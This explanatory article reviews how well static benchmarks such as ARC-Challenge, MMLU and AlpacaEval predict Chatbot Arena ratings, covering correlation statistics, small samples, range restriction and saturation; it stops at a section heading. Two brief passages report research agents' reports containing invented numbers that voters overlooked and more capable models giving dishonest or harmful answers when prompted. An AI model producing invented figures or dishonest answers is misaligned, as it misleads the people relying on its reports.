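# How Well Static Benchmarks Predict User Preference for Text-Only Language Models, and Why the Result May Not Hold for Speech

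## The benchmarks, the arena and how agreement between them is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers who have just trained one need to know whether it is better than the last one, and they can broadly find out in two ways. A static benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with automatic scoring, in which a program checks the answers against a key or a second language model judges them. In an interactive user evaluation, people put their own requests to the model and judge its replies, or researchers measure how well people do with its help. Benchmarks are cheaper and quicker than user evaluations, so developers rely on them and hope that the scores predict what users would think.

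Researchers test whether benchmarks predict user preference by calculating the correlation between benchmark scores and user ratings across a set of models. These comparisons often use ARC-Challenge, MMLU and AlpacaEval. The user ratings mostly come from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. The meaning of the correlation depends on how these scores and ratings are produced.

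### ARC-Challenge and MMLU: matching a key

ARC-Challenge, or ARC-C, consists of science questions that examiners wrote for schoolchildren of about 8 to 13. It is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, gathered 7,787 such questions. To pick out the hard ones, they ran two simple programs on every question. One searched a large body of web text for a sentence that matched the question together with one of the options. The other measured how often words from the question appear near words from each option. A question entered the Challenge Set only if both programs got it wrong. That left 2,590 questions, 1,172 of them in the test portion.

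One question is "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" The pupil chooses among luster, mass, weight and hardness, and the correct answer is luster. The word-counting program got it wrong because "mineral" often appears near "hardness" and "mass".

A system gets one point for choosing the right option, or 1/k points if it reports a k-way tie that includes the right option. The score is the total points divided by the number of questions, so blind guessing gets about 25%. In 2018, none of the systems that Clark and colleagues tested did significantly better than guessing.

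MMLU is broader and, in places, much harder. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes its 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students collected from freely available sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The test set has 14,079 of these questions, with at least 100 per subject. In one high-school mathematics question, 4 daps are worth 7 yaps, 5 yaps are worth 3 baps, and the test-taker must find how many daps are worth 42 baps. The options are 28, 21, 40 and 30, and the correct answer is 40.

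In the original MMLU procedure, the prompt contains up to five solved questions from the same subject, then the new question with its four options, and ends with the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The evaluator compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D and counts the highest as the model's choice, so the model never has to write a sentence. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% on this test, against 25% for guessing and 34.5% for crowdworkers without special training. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at roughly 89.8%, a figure that is partly an educated guess.

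That format is still in use. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) draws on the answers of 4,272 models to five-example, four-option MMLU prompts. Other evaluators let the model reason in writing first, then run a program that extracts the final choice from the text. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports ARC-Challenge scores both with direct answers and with reasoning. Because these are different tests with the same name, a comparison built from scores that various developers published may well mix them.

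Neither test measures the clarity or tone of a model's writing. A model gets the point for choosing the correct option whether its explanation would have been clear, rambling or rude, and the explanation is most of what a user sees. This alone is a reason to expect multiple-choice accuracy to predict user preference imperfectly, though it doesn't show how large the error is.

### AlpacaEval: beating a baseline in front of a judge

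Most requests people make to a chatbot have no answer key. AlpacaEval therefore uses an LLM judge, a language model that decides which of two answers is better, on a fixed list of 805 instructions. EvalScope's *AlpacaEval2.0*, a documentation page for a testing toolkit, gives the example of a request for the names of famous actors who began their careers on Broadway. The baseline's answer is a numbered list that starts with Sarah Jessica Parker. A new model wins the comparison if the judge prefers its answer to that list.

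The procedure runs as follows. The new model answers all 805 instructions. The software pairs each answer with the stored answer of a baseline model to the same instruction, puts the two in random order (judges can favor whichever comes first), and gives the pair to the judge. In the second version of the benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo is both baseline and judge. It does not return a plain verdict. The software reads off the probability with which the judge would pick the new model's answer, and Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define the raw win rate as the average of those probabilities, times 100:

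win rate = 100 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈₀₅) / 805

Suppose there were only four instructions, and the judge's probabilities of preferring the new model were 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The win rate would be their average, 45%. If the two models swapped roles, it would be 55%. A baseline compared with itself gets exactly 50%, because each pair of identical answers counts as half a win.

A win rate can therefore be interpreted only if the opponent is known. In the first version of AlpacaEval, GPT-4 won 95.3% of its comparisons against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, according to the benchmark's documentation. In the second version, its raw win rate is 23.6%, mainly because the baseline is a stronger model, although the judge also changed.

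AlpacaEval's attraction is its low price. A full run takes under three minutes and costs less than $10, while the human judgments its developers bought for comparison cost $300 per thousand. But the judge model has biases that answer quality doesn't explain, especially toward long answers.

Dubois and colleagues describe AlpacaEval as a cheap approximation to Chatbot Arena and treat the arena's ranking as the target. A high correlation between the two therefore shows that the approximation works. A high correlation between the arena and a multiple-choice test such as MMLU would be more surprising, because nobody designed MMLU to predict user votes.

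### Chatbot Arena: votes on users' own prompts

A group of researchers, most of them at UC Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena in the spring of 2023 under the name LMSYS. The site, now called Arena, had collected more than 82 million votes by June 2026, by its own count (Arena, 2026).

Chatbot Arena's voting procedure has stayed close to the one Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) described at its launch. A visitor types any request, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can vote at once or keep chatting with both until one seems better. The models' names appear only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) add that voters who can't decide may choose "tie" or "both are bad". They chose comparisons over marks out of ten because it is easier for thousands of strangers to pick the better of two answers than to apply the same grading scale.

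The arena prompts are not much like exam questions. One user asked for a game like Hangman that draws a snowman, downloads an English dictionary and picks words for three levels of difficulty. Another, in a sample that LMSYS published, asked for a scene from a novel in which a wicked lamia coils around a wisecracking adventurer, a request that has no answer key.

Most arena conversations involve little interaction. Chiang and colleagues counted an average of 1.3 turns per conversation, a turn being one request and its reply. In *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, LMArena (the site's name at the time) similarly found that only 17.76% of the first votes in a session followed more than one turn, based on votes from the spring and summer of 2025. The site had by then begun to let people continue after voting, with a new pair of models, but about 70% of all votes were still first votes. The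 typical arena vote is therefore based on one request and one reply from each model. People who work with a model for an hour may form a different opinion, which the arena would mostly not record.

### From votes to ratings

Each vote records which model won a single battle. To rank fifty models, many of which have rarely met, the arena has to combine these votes into one score per model. It first used Elo ratings, the chess system, which adjusts both players' scores after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, who improve and decline, but the ability of a model with fixed weights doesn't change. LMSYS's December 2023 update, *Chatbot Arena*, announced a switch to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the votes at once and disregards their order. Arena's *FAQ* still lists it as the method.

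The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each contestant has a single strength, and that the difference between two strengths fixes the odds. On the arena's scale, if model A has rating a and model B has rating b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

The fitting procedure finds the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Chiang and colleagues write the same formula with the constant e in place of 10 and without the 400, which changes only the scale of the ratings.

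In the December 2023 update, GPT-4 Turbo was rated 1217 and GPT-3.5 Turbo (the June 2023 version) 1112, a gap of 105 points. GPT-4 Turbo's expected win rate is therefore 1/(1 + 10^(−105/400)) ≈ 1/1.546 ≈ 0.647, so users should prefer it in about 65 out of 100 battles between the two.

Chiang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo had a 77% win rate over 1,991 battles between those two models, well above the predicted 65%. Ties may account for part of the difference, since counting them as half-wins pulls a prediction toward 50%. The rest arises because a single rating per model can't reproduce the win rate of every pairing.

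A small gap between two ratings predicts a nearly even split of wins. Claude 2.1 was rated 1118 in the same table, six points above GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gives it a predicted win rate of 51% against that model. A 400-point gap gives 91%. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding 100 to every rating would not change them. LMArena therefore fixed Mixtral 8x7B's rating at 1114 and measured all other models relative to it. Because neighbors on the list are often too close to separate, Arena now shows each model's rank beside its score, along with the range of ranks that the statistical uncertainty allows.

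The ratings inherit whatever is wrong with the votes, and Chiang and colleagues themselves expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers.

### Three ways to express agreement

Once every model has a benchmark score and an arena rating, a correlation coefficient summarizes how closely the two agree as a number between −1 and 1. Three coefficients are in common use, and they give different values on the same data, so it matters which one a study reports.

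Pearson's r measures how close the points, one per model, lie to a straight line. Its numerator is the sum, over all models, of (benchmark score − average benchmark score) × (rating − average rating). Its denominator is the square root of (the sum of the squared benchmark differences × the sum of the squared rating differences).

Spearman's ρ throws away the scores and keeps only the ranks. It is Pearson's r computed on ranks, and when no two models tie it reduces to

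ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models.

Kendall's τ looks at pairs of models. A pair is concordant if the benchmark and the users put the same model ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With no ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here are six invented models.

| Model | Benchmark score | Arena rating | Benchmark rank | Arena rank | d² |
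|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 1150 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 84% | 1190 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 79% | 1060 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 75% | 1120 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 66% | 1090 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 52% | 1010 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. Six models make 15 pairs. The benchmark and user rankings put three of them in opposite orders (A and B, C and D, C and E) and the other twelve in the same order, so τ = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60. Pearson's r, from the raw scores, is 0.82.

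These three numbers describe the same table and differ only in how they are calculated, so a τ of 0.60 in one study does not mean worse agreement than a ρ of 0.77 in another. Kendall's τ has the most practical interpretation, because (τ + 1)/2 is the share of model pairs that the benchmark orders correctly, in this case 80%. That is close to what a developer choosing between two models wants to know.

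Dubois and colleagues used Spearman's ρ to compare AlpacaEval with the arena because the Bradley–Terry formula makes the relationship between win rates and ratings nonlinear. Widening the rating gap from 0 to 100 points raises the expected win rate from 50% to 64%, while widening it from 400 to 500 raises it only from 91% to 95%. This curve would lower Pearson's r even if the two rankings were identical. A drawback of using ranks is that swapping two models with adjacent ranks lowers ρ by the same amount whether their ratings are nearly equal or far apart.

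All three coefficients also depend heavily on which models are in the set. Removing F, which everyone agrees is weak, lowers r from 0.82 to 0.59, ρ from 0.77 to 0.60 and τ from 0.60 to 0.40. The coefficients fall because the remaining models are closer in quality and so harder to rank, even though the benchmark is no worse than before. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. Conversely, a researcher can raise almost any correlation by adding a few very weak models.

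### Six models are six data points

Agreement between benchmarks and the arena is measured across models, so a study that compares six models has six data points. Zheng and colleagues had 4,700 votes in the arena's first week, which produced nine ratings, and 4.7 million votes would still have produced nine. More votes make each rating more precise, and more questions do the same for each benchmark score, but neither adds data points to the comparison.

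Two evaluations can agree only moderately on individual answers and still rank models very similarly. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, its original GPT-4 judge matched the majority of human annotators on 69.2% of individual comparisons, while a single human matched the majority of the others on 65.7%. Yet the ranking of models from the judge's verdicts had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the ranking from human verdicts. Much of the noise in individual verdicts averages out over hundreds of instructions. The documentation warns that the 0.97 is "not very reliable" because it is based on only nine models.

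How unreliable? There is a standard approximation for the 95% interval around a correlation r from n models:

tanh(atanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

The function atanh stretches the scale near 1, where correlations bunch up, which makes the error roughly symmetric. The formula adds and subtracts a margin on this stretched scale, then uses tanh to convert the two ends back to correlations. The margin depends only on n, not on the number of votes.

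Suppose a study finds r = 0.8, which suggests strong agreement. The Fisher transformation of r is atanh(0.8) = 1.099, and the width of the confidence interval around that value depends on how many models the study included.

| Models | Margin | Approximate 95% interval for r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.132 | −0.03 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.741 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.322 | 0.65 to 0.89 |

With six models, the data are compatible with both a benchmark that predicts user preference almost perfectly and one that is useless. With ten, a useless benchmark is unlikely, but almost any other level of agreement is still possible. With forty, the estimate is precise enough to act on. Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval with the arena using 38 models, which is a large sample by the standards of this literature.

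The formula is only a rule of thumb here. It was derived for Pearson's r when both variables follow a bell curve. Its margins are somewhat too narrow for Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ needs a different margin, and with six or ten models the formula is rough even for Pearson's r. It also assumes that the models are drawn independently from a larger population, but many are variants of the same few base models. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* notes limited diversity of origin and architecture even among its 4,272 models. Ten models from three families provide less information than ten unrelated ones, so the true uncertainty is often wider than the table suggests.

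## Comparisons of published leaderboards

The easiest way to check a benchmark against user preference is to compare published leaderboards. A researcher finds the models that appear on both the benchmark's leaderboard and the arena's, then calculates the correlation between the two. Several groups did this in 2024, usually to show that their own benchmark correlated with the arena better than existing ones did. Their results for the same benchmark can differ widely.

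### The claim of correlations above 0.8

The boldest summary of this evidence is in *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (Li, Held et al., 2025), which states that ARC-C, MMLU and AlpacaEval all correlate above 0.8 with interactive user evaluation. It cites the length-control paper by Dubois and colleagues for these text figures. It contrasts them with its own results on speech benchmarks, which agreed only weakly with users.

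That paper's text supports only the AlpacaEval part of the claim. Dubois and colleagues report a Spearman correlation with the arena of 0.94 for AlpacaEval's raw win rates and 0.98 with length control, over 38 models. They give no coefficient for MMLU or ARC-C in the text. Li and colleagues may have read those two numbers off a chart, since the paper opens with a chart of correlations and AlpacaEval's documentation refers to another that compares several benchmarks, but neither text confirms them. If MMLU and ARC-C were in the comparison, each had at least 25 models in common with the arena, as the comparison required.

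A loose citation wouldn't matter much if everyone else's numbers agreed with it, but they don't.

### What other comparisons found

The most favorable figures for MMLU come from a group at Google. In *Chatbot Arena Estimate*, Spangher, Li and colleagues (2025) compared MMLU scores with arena ratings for strong models of 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.77. *Project MPG* (2024), an earlier preprint of the same work, also reports a rank correlation of 0.85. The reported p-values are consistent with a sample of twelve models, which would give an approximate confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.93 for the Pearson correlation.

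The preprint also has a comparison that the published paper dropped. The group's own small mixture of public tests followed the arena more closely than MMLU did on raw scores (0.92 against 0.77) but less closely on ranks (0.69 against 0.85).

There is less direct evidence on ARC. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) tested 17 models on translations of ARC, MMLU and three other benchmarks, and calculated separate arena ratings from the votes in each language. Accuracy on the translated ARC correlated strongly and positively with the ratings in every language, but many of the smaller languages had few votes, so their ratings are uncertain.

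*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports much less favorable numbers. Zhao and colleagues built a system in which two models debate a question and a committee of other models picks the winner, and they wanted to show that it followed the arena better than existing benchmarks did. They picked nine models from the arena's top 30, taking the best or latest of each popular family. For these models, the Spearman correlation with the arena was 0.56 for MMLU and 0.37 for GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. It was −0.15, slightly worse than a random ordering, for the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six automatically scored tests. Length-controlled AlpacaEval did far better, at 0.82. Zhao and colleagues then added six newly released models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and recalculated the correlations.

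A third comparison comes from LMSYS, which ran the arena. In April 2024, its *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* introduced Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from arena users. An LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4. The 20-model comparison also includes MT-Bench, an older set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers.

The table gives rank correlations (Spearman's ρ) with Chatbot Arena. A dash means that the text gives no figure.

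| | Dubois and colleagues | LMSYS | Zhao and colleagues, first set | Zhao and colleagues, extended set | *Project MPG* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 38 | 20 | 9 | 15 | 12 |
| Range of models | Drawn from a leaderboard that runs from GPT-4 Turbo to weak 7B models | GPT-4 Turbo to Vicuna 33B | GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 70B | The same, plus six newer models | Strong models of 2024 |
| MMLU | – | – | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
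| GPQA | – | – | 0.37 | 0.63 | – |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | – | – | −0.15 | 0.33 | – |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.76 | – |
| MT-Bench | – | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.89 | – |
| Arena-Hard | – | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.45 | – |

AlpacaEval exceeds 0.8 in three of its four columns and falls just short in the fourth, so that part of the claim by Li and colleagues is reasonably well supported. Whether the claim holds for MMLU depends on which dozen models a researcher chose.

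Much of the disagreement is noise from small samples. When Zhao and colleagues added six models, Arena-Hard's correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 and the Open LLM Leaderboard's rose from −0.15 to 0.33, although the questions on both stayed the same. By the rule of thumb, the interval around MMLU's correlation of 0.56 on nine models runs from −0.16 to 0.89, which includes the 0.85 from *Project MPG*.

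Some of the nine-model figures probably come from even fewer models. The unrounded AlpacaEval figure is 0.8214, which Spearman's formula can't produce from nine models without ties. It does produce 0.8214 from seven models whose squared rank differences add up to 10. Similarly, MT-Bench's 0.8286 fits six models. The missing models most likely had no published score on those benchmarks.

*MixEval* (Ni, Xue et al., 2024) makes the broadest comparison. It excludes scores reported by a model's own developer and takes each benchmark's scores from a single public leaderboard, so that differences in prompt format could not change the ranking. Most benchmarks matched the arena's ranking only loosely. Ten of 13 general benchmarks had a Spearman correlation with it above 0.5, but only one of eight specialized benchmarks did. The correlation was 0.78 for GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), 0.58 for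 ARC-Easy (the questions not included in ARC-Challenge) and 0.37 for BoolQ (yes/no questions that people had typed into Google).

The MMLU and ARC-C coefficients appear only in the paper's heat map, not in its text. Ni and colleagues do write that their own benchmark, at up to 0.96, is about 10% ahead of the best existing one, so the coefficients for MMLU, ARC-C and AlpacaEval could be at most about 0.87. That is well below the 0.98 that Dubois and colleagues found for AlpacaEval. Ni and colleagues suggest that such gaps arise because they used all the models on each leaderboard, while a benchmark's developers may have used only a selection.

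Their figures also show that similarity to the questions people ask does not explain how well a benchmark correlates with the arena. BoolQ correlates poorly even though its questions are real searches, while GSM8K correlates well even though it consists entirely of arithmetic word problems. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge cover the same school science but have quite different correlations with the arena, so difficulty probably matters as much as subject.

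### Counting only the differences that are certain

Because rank correlations ignore how close two models' scores are, LMSYS proposed a stricter measure called the agreement score. It is an average over every pair of models that the arena can separate with 95% confidence. The benchmark gets +1 for a pair if it also separates the two with confidence and in the same order, −1 if it separates them with confidence in the opposite order, and 0 if it can't separate them.

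MT-Bench and length-controlled AlpacaEval both had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the arena. Their agreement scores were 26% and 81%.

MT-Bench's agreement score is much lower despite the same correlation, almost entirely because pairs of models it cannot separate count as zero. Twenty models make 190 pairs. The arena could separate 163 of them (85.8%), while MT-Bench could separate only 43 (22.6%) because it has just 160 graded answers per model. An agreement score of 26% over 163 pairs is a net total of about 43 correct pairs, so MT-Bench must have correctly ranked practically every pair it could separate. Its low separability is still a serious weakness for a developer choosing between two similar versions of a model, since the test usually won't show which is better.

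Yet the forecasts based on AlpacaEval were worse. LMSYS also turned each benchmark's scores and error margins into probabilities that one model would outrank another in the arena, and measured their average squared error, known as the Brier score. A perfect score is zero, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

| Basis of the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.07 |
| 20,000 arena votes | 0.08 |
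| MT-Bench | 0.09 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.11 |

AlpacaEval's narrow error margins count in its favor when it ranks models in the right order, and heavily against it when the order is wrong. MT-Bench has wide margins, so it rarely ranks models in the wrong order with high confidence.

Arena-Hard scores best on every measure in the post, but there are reasons to discount this a little. LMSYS built it from arena users' prompts and used the arena as the standard, which gave it an advantage over AlpacaEval, whose instructions are simpler. The result also depends heavily on the judge. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus on the same 500 prompts lowered the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.77 and agreement from 89% to 67%.

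### How a narrow range of models lowers the correlation

Simple algebra shows how large the effect of range restriction can be. Suppose a model's benchmark score rises in a straight line with its arena rating, plus some noise, and choose the units so that the variance of the scores is 1. If the correlation is r, the ratings account for r² of that variance and the noise for the other 1 − r². Now keep only a narrower band of models, so that the standard deviation of their ratings shrinks to a fraction u of what it was. The part due to the ratings falls to r²u², while the noise stays at 1 − r². The new correlation is the square root of the new share:

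r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r = 0.9 and the spread of scores is cut to 30% of its original value, the correlation falls to 0.27 / √(0.19 + 0.073), or about 0.53, even though the questions are the same.

The effect shows up in real scores. Ni and colleagues list arena ratings for 34 models, from GPT-4o at 1287 down to MPT-7B-Chat at 927, alongside each model's accuracy on the MMLU questions in MixEval. The rank correlation between rating and accuracy is 0.92 over all 34 models and 0.66 over the ten with the highest ratings. Among those ten, the standard deviation of the ratings is 44% of its value for the full set, and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.72 for that reduction. This is close to the observed 0.66, considering that the formula was made for Pearson's r and that a correlation over ten models can vary a lot by chance.

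Both numbers are correct. The 0.92 is useful for judging whether MMLU questions can distinguish a good model from a poor one, but the 0.66 is more relevant to a developer choosing between two strong candidates.

Range restriction helps explain why Dubois and colleagues, who used 38 models, got a higher figure for AlpacaEval than anyone else, but not why LMSYS got 0.91 and Zhao and colleagues 0.82. The 20 models in the LMSYS comparison are called top models, but they also had to be on AlpacaEval's leaderboard, so they include Llama 2 70B and Vicuna 33B. Zhao and colleagues' first nine models span nearly the same range, so the gap between these two studies is more likely due to sample size.

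The comparisons also use different versions of the arena ranking. LMSYS used the ratings of April 13, 2024, and Ni and colleagues used those of May 1. LMSYS and Zhao and colleagues counted only English-language votes, while the main MixEval figures include votes in all languages. Ni and colleagues found that the English-only and all-language rankings correlate at slightly less than 0.96. A benchmark that correlates at 0.98 with one of these rankings therefore matches it more closely than the other ranking does, so a difference of two or three hundredths should not be given much weight.

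### Negative correlations among research agents

The most striking disagreement so far involves deep research agents, a newer kind of system in which a language model searches the web over many steps and writes up what it finds. *DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from Search Arena, a public voting site for these agents, with six existing benchmarks for them.

| Benchmark | Models | Spearman's ρ with Search Arena |
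|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 5 | 0.76 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 4 | 0.40 |
| LiveNewsBench | 4 | 0.20 |
| LiveSearchBench | 4 | −0.11 |
| LiveResearchBench | 4 | −0.63 |
| Deep Research Bench (FutureSearch) | 6 | −0.90 |

The last row covers only four models, too few to show that users like the highest-scoring ones least. There are only 24 ways to order four models, and five of those give a correlation of −0.6 or lower, so a benchmark with random scores would do that about one time in five.

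The user ranking is also shaky. GPT-5.1-Search leads Search Arena with 1201 points, and the other five agents all score between 1125 and 1142. A 17-point gap means that users prefer the higher-rated agent in only 52% of comparisons, so there is little user preference among these five for a benchmark to predict.

FutureSearch's result is harder to dismiss because it covers six models and also has a Pearson correlation of −0.86. GPT-5.1-Search is rated so far above the rest that the correlation could only be this negative if it scored well below average on the test. The disagreement between the test and the ratings is therefore probably real, and it comes mostly from a single model.

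Users may also be wrong. Gao and colleagues built an automated examiner that checks agents' reports against web pages. Its ranking matched Search Arena's except for one swap at the bottom, where it put Claude Opus 4.1 below a Perplexity agent. They suggest that voters liked Claude's writing and overlooked invented numbers that the examiner penalized.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Their scores then cluster near the maximum, and the differences between them come from luck and mistakes in the answer key.

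On ARC-C's 1,172 test questions, scores of 95% and 96% differ by only 12 questions. Chance alone can easily produce that gap, since the 95% margin of error on the difference between two such scores is about 1.7 points if the models' errors are independent. MMLU has twelve times as many questions and so a much smaller margin, but more questions don't correct errors in the answer key. Ni and colleagues found an MMLU question about how many men Elizabeth Taylor had been divorced from, for which the key lists seven. The correct answer is six, because one of her seven husbands died while they were married. Reka Edge, a small model, answered six and was marked wrong.

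The effect on rankings was already visible in 2024. On MixEval's standard version, the three leading models scored within a point of each other, with GPT-4 Turbo at 88.8%, Claude 3 Opus at 88.1% and GPT-4o at 87.9%. Users rated GPT-4o the highest of the three, 31 rating points above GPT-4 Turbo. On the harder version, GPT-4o also scored highest of the three, at 64.7%, one to two points ahead of the others.

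Saturation and range restriction both lower the correlation between benchmark scores and user preference among strong models. Only saturation is a fault in the test, and harder questions can fix it. They don't help with range restriction, because users can barely tell the models apart.

None of these comparisons tested whether MMLU and ARC-C still separate the leading models in 2026, but there are signs that they do not. RLHF Book's lecture slides, *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, describe a shift from short exam-style prompts to tests in which models work as agents. The later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard includes MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and omits ARC. Developers still report ARC-C for smaller open models, as in the EngGPT2 comparison, and it may well still separate those models. The strongest models of 2026 are far ahead of those that scored in the high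 eighties two years earlier, so it would be surprising if either test could distinguish much between them.

### Choosing and weighting the questions

One remedy for a benchmark that predicts user preference poorly is to keep its questions and answer keys but change which questions count. Ni and colleagues did this by selecting benchmark questions similar to those people ask on the web. They fine-tuned a language model to identify questions that people had written on web pages, used it to find two million in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and filtered these with GPT-4 Turbo. They then converted each remaining web question, and every question in a pool of 18 benchmarks (including MMLU and ARC), into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and replaced each web question with its nearest match in the pool. The resulting test has 4,000 questions that resemble what people ask,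 and it still has an answer key.

MixEval had a rank correlation of 0.93 with Chatbot Arena, and its hard version reached 0.96. The hard version contains 1,000 of MixEval's questions, sampled to favor those that many models had missed, with misses by stronger models counting more. A limit on how far the mix of topics could shift kept math questions from dominating the hard version.

Ni and colleagues compared MixEval with a mixture that kept MixEval's share of questions from each source benchmark but chose the questions at random. The random mixture correlated clearly less well with the arena than MixEval did, and hardly better than a mixture with equal shares, which is good evidence that the matching helped. They also report that the matched part of each of ten large benchmarks correlated better with the arena than the full benchmark did, with gains above 40% for BoolQ and three others.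 This evidence is weaker because the scores for existing benchmarks came from public leaderboards, while Ni and colleagues ran MixEval themselves on models from GPT-4o down to MPT-7B-Chat. A wider range of models would raise the correlation whatever the questions were.

The matching did not use arena votes. Spangher and colleagues, by contrast, tried several ways of combining their tests and kept the one that correlated best with the arena. With about a dozen models, trying enough combinations will eventually produce a high correlation by chance, so their correlation of 0.92 is probably too high.

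The alternative to dropping questions is to weight them. Suppose a test has three questions. Model A gets the first two right, and model B gets only the third. With equal weights, A scores 67% and B scores 33%. If users prefer B, weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 give A 40% and B 60%, which matches their preference. This match isn't evidence that the weights predict preference, because they were chosen to produce it. With thousands of questions and models, researchers can check whether the weights also match user preference for models that weren't used to set them.

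Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, ran that check on question-by-question results from the later Open LLM Leaderboard, with 4,364 models and 21,065 questions. A model's score s is the weighted sum of its results. For every pair in which model i should rank above model j, the training procedure adds a penalty of

log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

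which is close to zero when i is far ahead and grows steadily as j overtakes it. The procedure adjusts the weights until the total penalty is as small as possible. Gutierrez and colleagues trained the weights on smaller models and tested them on larger ones.

For models of 30 billion parameters or more, the unweighted average had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the target ranking for helpfulness. The best of the 52 tasks had a correlation of 0.50, and the average with learned weights had 0.71. Reweighting raised the share of model pairs in the right order from about 60% to 77%.

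The target rankings, however, came from reward models rather than user votes. Reward models are trained to predict which answer a person would prefer. Gutierrez and colleagues used them to score the language models' answers to a separate set of 541 prompts, then ranked the language models by those scores. One of the two preference datasets used to train the reward models consists of judgments by GPT-4. The 0.71 correlation therefore measures agreement with simulated human preferences, and it depends heavily on which reward model is used. With a different reward model for helpfulness, built on GPT-2, the correlation on the same large models was 0.05 before reweighting and only 0.39 after. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that reweighting requires a benchmark that already has some positive relation to the preference in question.

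It also needs a lot of data, since learning the weights took around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. The right twenty models could be enough, but Gutierrez and colleagues could identify them only by trying many groups and looking at the results. In all the comparisons above, Chatbot Arena's voters had rated far fewer than 1,000 models. As Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge, someone who already has a reliable ranking of that many models may not need a new benchmark to rank them.

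## Studies that collected their own human ratings

Researchers who collect their own ratings instead of using published leaderboards can choose the models, run every benchmark themselves, and decide what people judge. But human ratings are expensive, so these studies rarely cover more than a dozen models.

### Four sizes of Llama 2

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) collected by far the most ratings per model in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*. Most of the team worked at Meta, and they studied four versions of its Llama 2 Chat model, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They chose these four because the models differed in little except size.

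The prompts covered common uses of a chatbot, such as naming the tallest mountain in the world, explaining how to make minestrone, and writing a friendlier version of "I need you to stop parking in my space". For the multi-turn conversations, one group talked to all the models for 3 to 15 turns and a different group judged the conversations. The judges saw a Llama conversation next to one with GPT-3.5 and rated their preference from 1 (Llama much better) to 7 (GPT-3.5 much better). At least three people judged each of 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn comparisons, and 2,104 people took part. None of them judged answers to their own requests, so the study measures human preference but is not quite an interactive user evaluation.

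Schaeffer and colleagues then ran the four models on standard benchmarks, which gave 160 scores per model because each MMLU subject and each part of several other tests counted separately. They averaged the human ratings within each of 55 categories and subcategories, such as poetry or job-search advice, and correlated every benchmark score with every human average, for a total of 8,800 correlations.

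Most of the correlations were strongly positive. ARC and several MMLU subjects, including nutrition, sociology and college computer science, had some of the highest average correlations with the human ratings. OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, had little or no correlation with them.

Models with higher benchmark scores mostly got worse human ratings in three categories: safety, prompts designed to draw out dishonest answers, and prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to push into bad behavior, or that existing safety benchmarks are poor. Ratings in two other categories, language assistance and open question answering, were unrelated to scores on most benchmarks.

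The paper concludes from four models that benchmarks can be "surprisingly reliable predictors of human preferences". Four models are too few to establish this finding, which would otherwise settle much of the question for text.

### Size explains too much

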